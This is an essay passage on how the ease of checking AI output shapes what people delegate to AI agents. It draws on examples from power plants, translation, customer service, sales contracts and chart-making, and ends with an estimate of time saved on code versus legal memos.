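An AI can play Slay the Spire very well and its results can be checked exactly, but people play the game for fun and have little reason to delegate it. Power plant operators score high on Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index because software can simulate their work and verify the outcome. A plant's owner may still want a person in charge, since a mistake could cut off a city's electricity. Data entry scores highest of any occupation on the index, at 76 out of 100, although record-keeping came last among the ten tasks in Epoch AI's survey of AI use.

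People also delegate translation and customer service to AI, even though the results are hard to check. They read foreign websites through machine translation without checking it, because they couldn't read the sites otherwise. A firm whose AI agent answers customers can count complaints, but it can't easily tell whether a customer who never wrote back got the right answer or gave up. Delegation can still be worthwhile if most errors are minor and customers can ask for a person.

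The same is true of some office work. Wilmers and colleagues report that as agents spread through Anthropic, the company closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. They also found that the same employees produced more over time. A firm can count signed contracts, but the count doesn't show whether the terms were good.

One case at Epoch AI comes close to separating the effect of AI ability from the effect of easy checking. Its researchers could always judge a basic chart by looking at it, but they began to automate part of their chart-making only once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Checking was already easy, so the improvement in ability led them to delegate.

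### How much of the claim stands?

The law is more convincing about training than about delegation. We know how easy checking helps improve a model, and formal mathematics advanced about as fast as the law predicts. But fields did not advance strictly in order of how easy they are to check. Computer use lagged despite easy scoring, and freelance work improved quickly without it. Rubrics, money and skills learned on other tasks can partly make up for the lack of an exact check.

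Checks that are easy for developers to run help delegation mainly by making agents better. They speed up the user's own review only if the user has access to them too. A field can therefore be easy for developers to check but hard for users, and AI ability in it can advance quickly while users remain unable to judge the results.

The balance between the two may change as agents improve. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes the newest model as almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, though still uneven. Suppose the agent in the earlier example reached an acceptance rate of 95% on both code and legal memos. Delegating code would then save 85% of production time, and delegating memos would save 45%. The 40-point difference would come entirely from checking time, so checking time would have more influence on what users delegate, unless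 they stopped checking.
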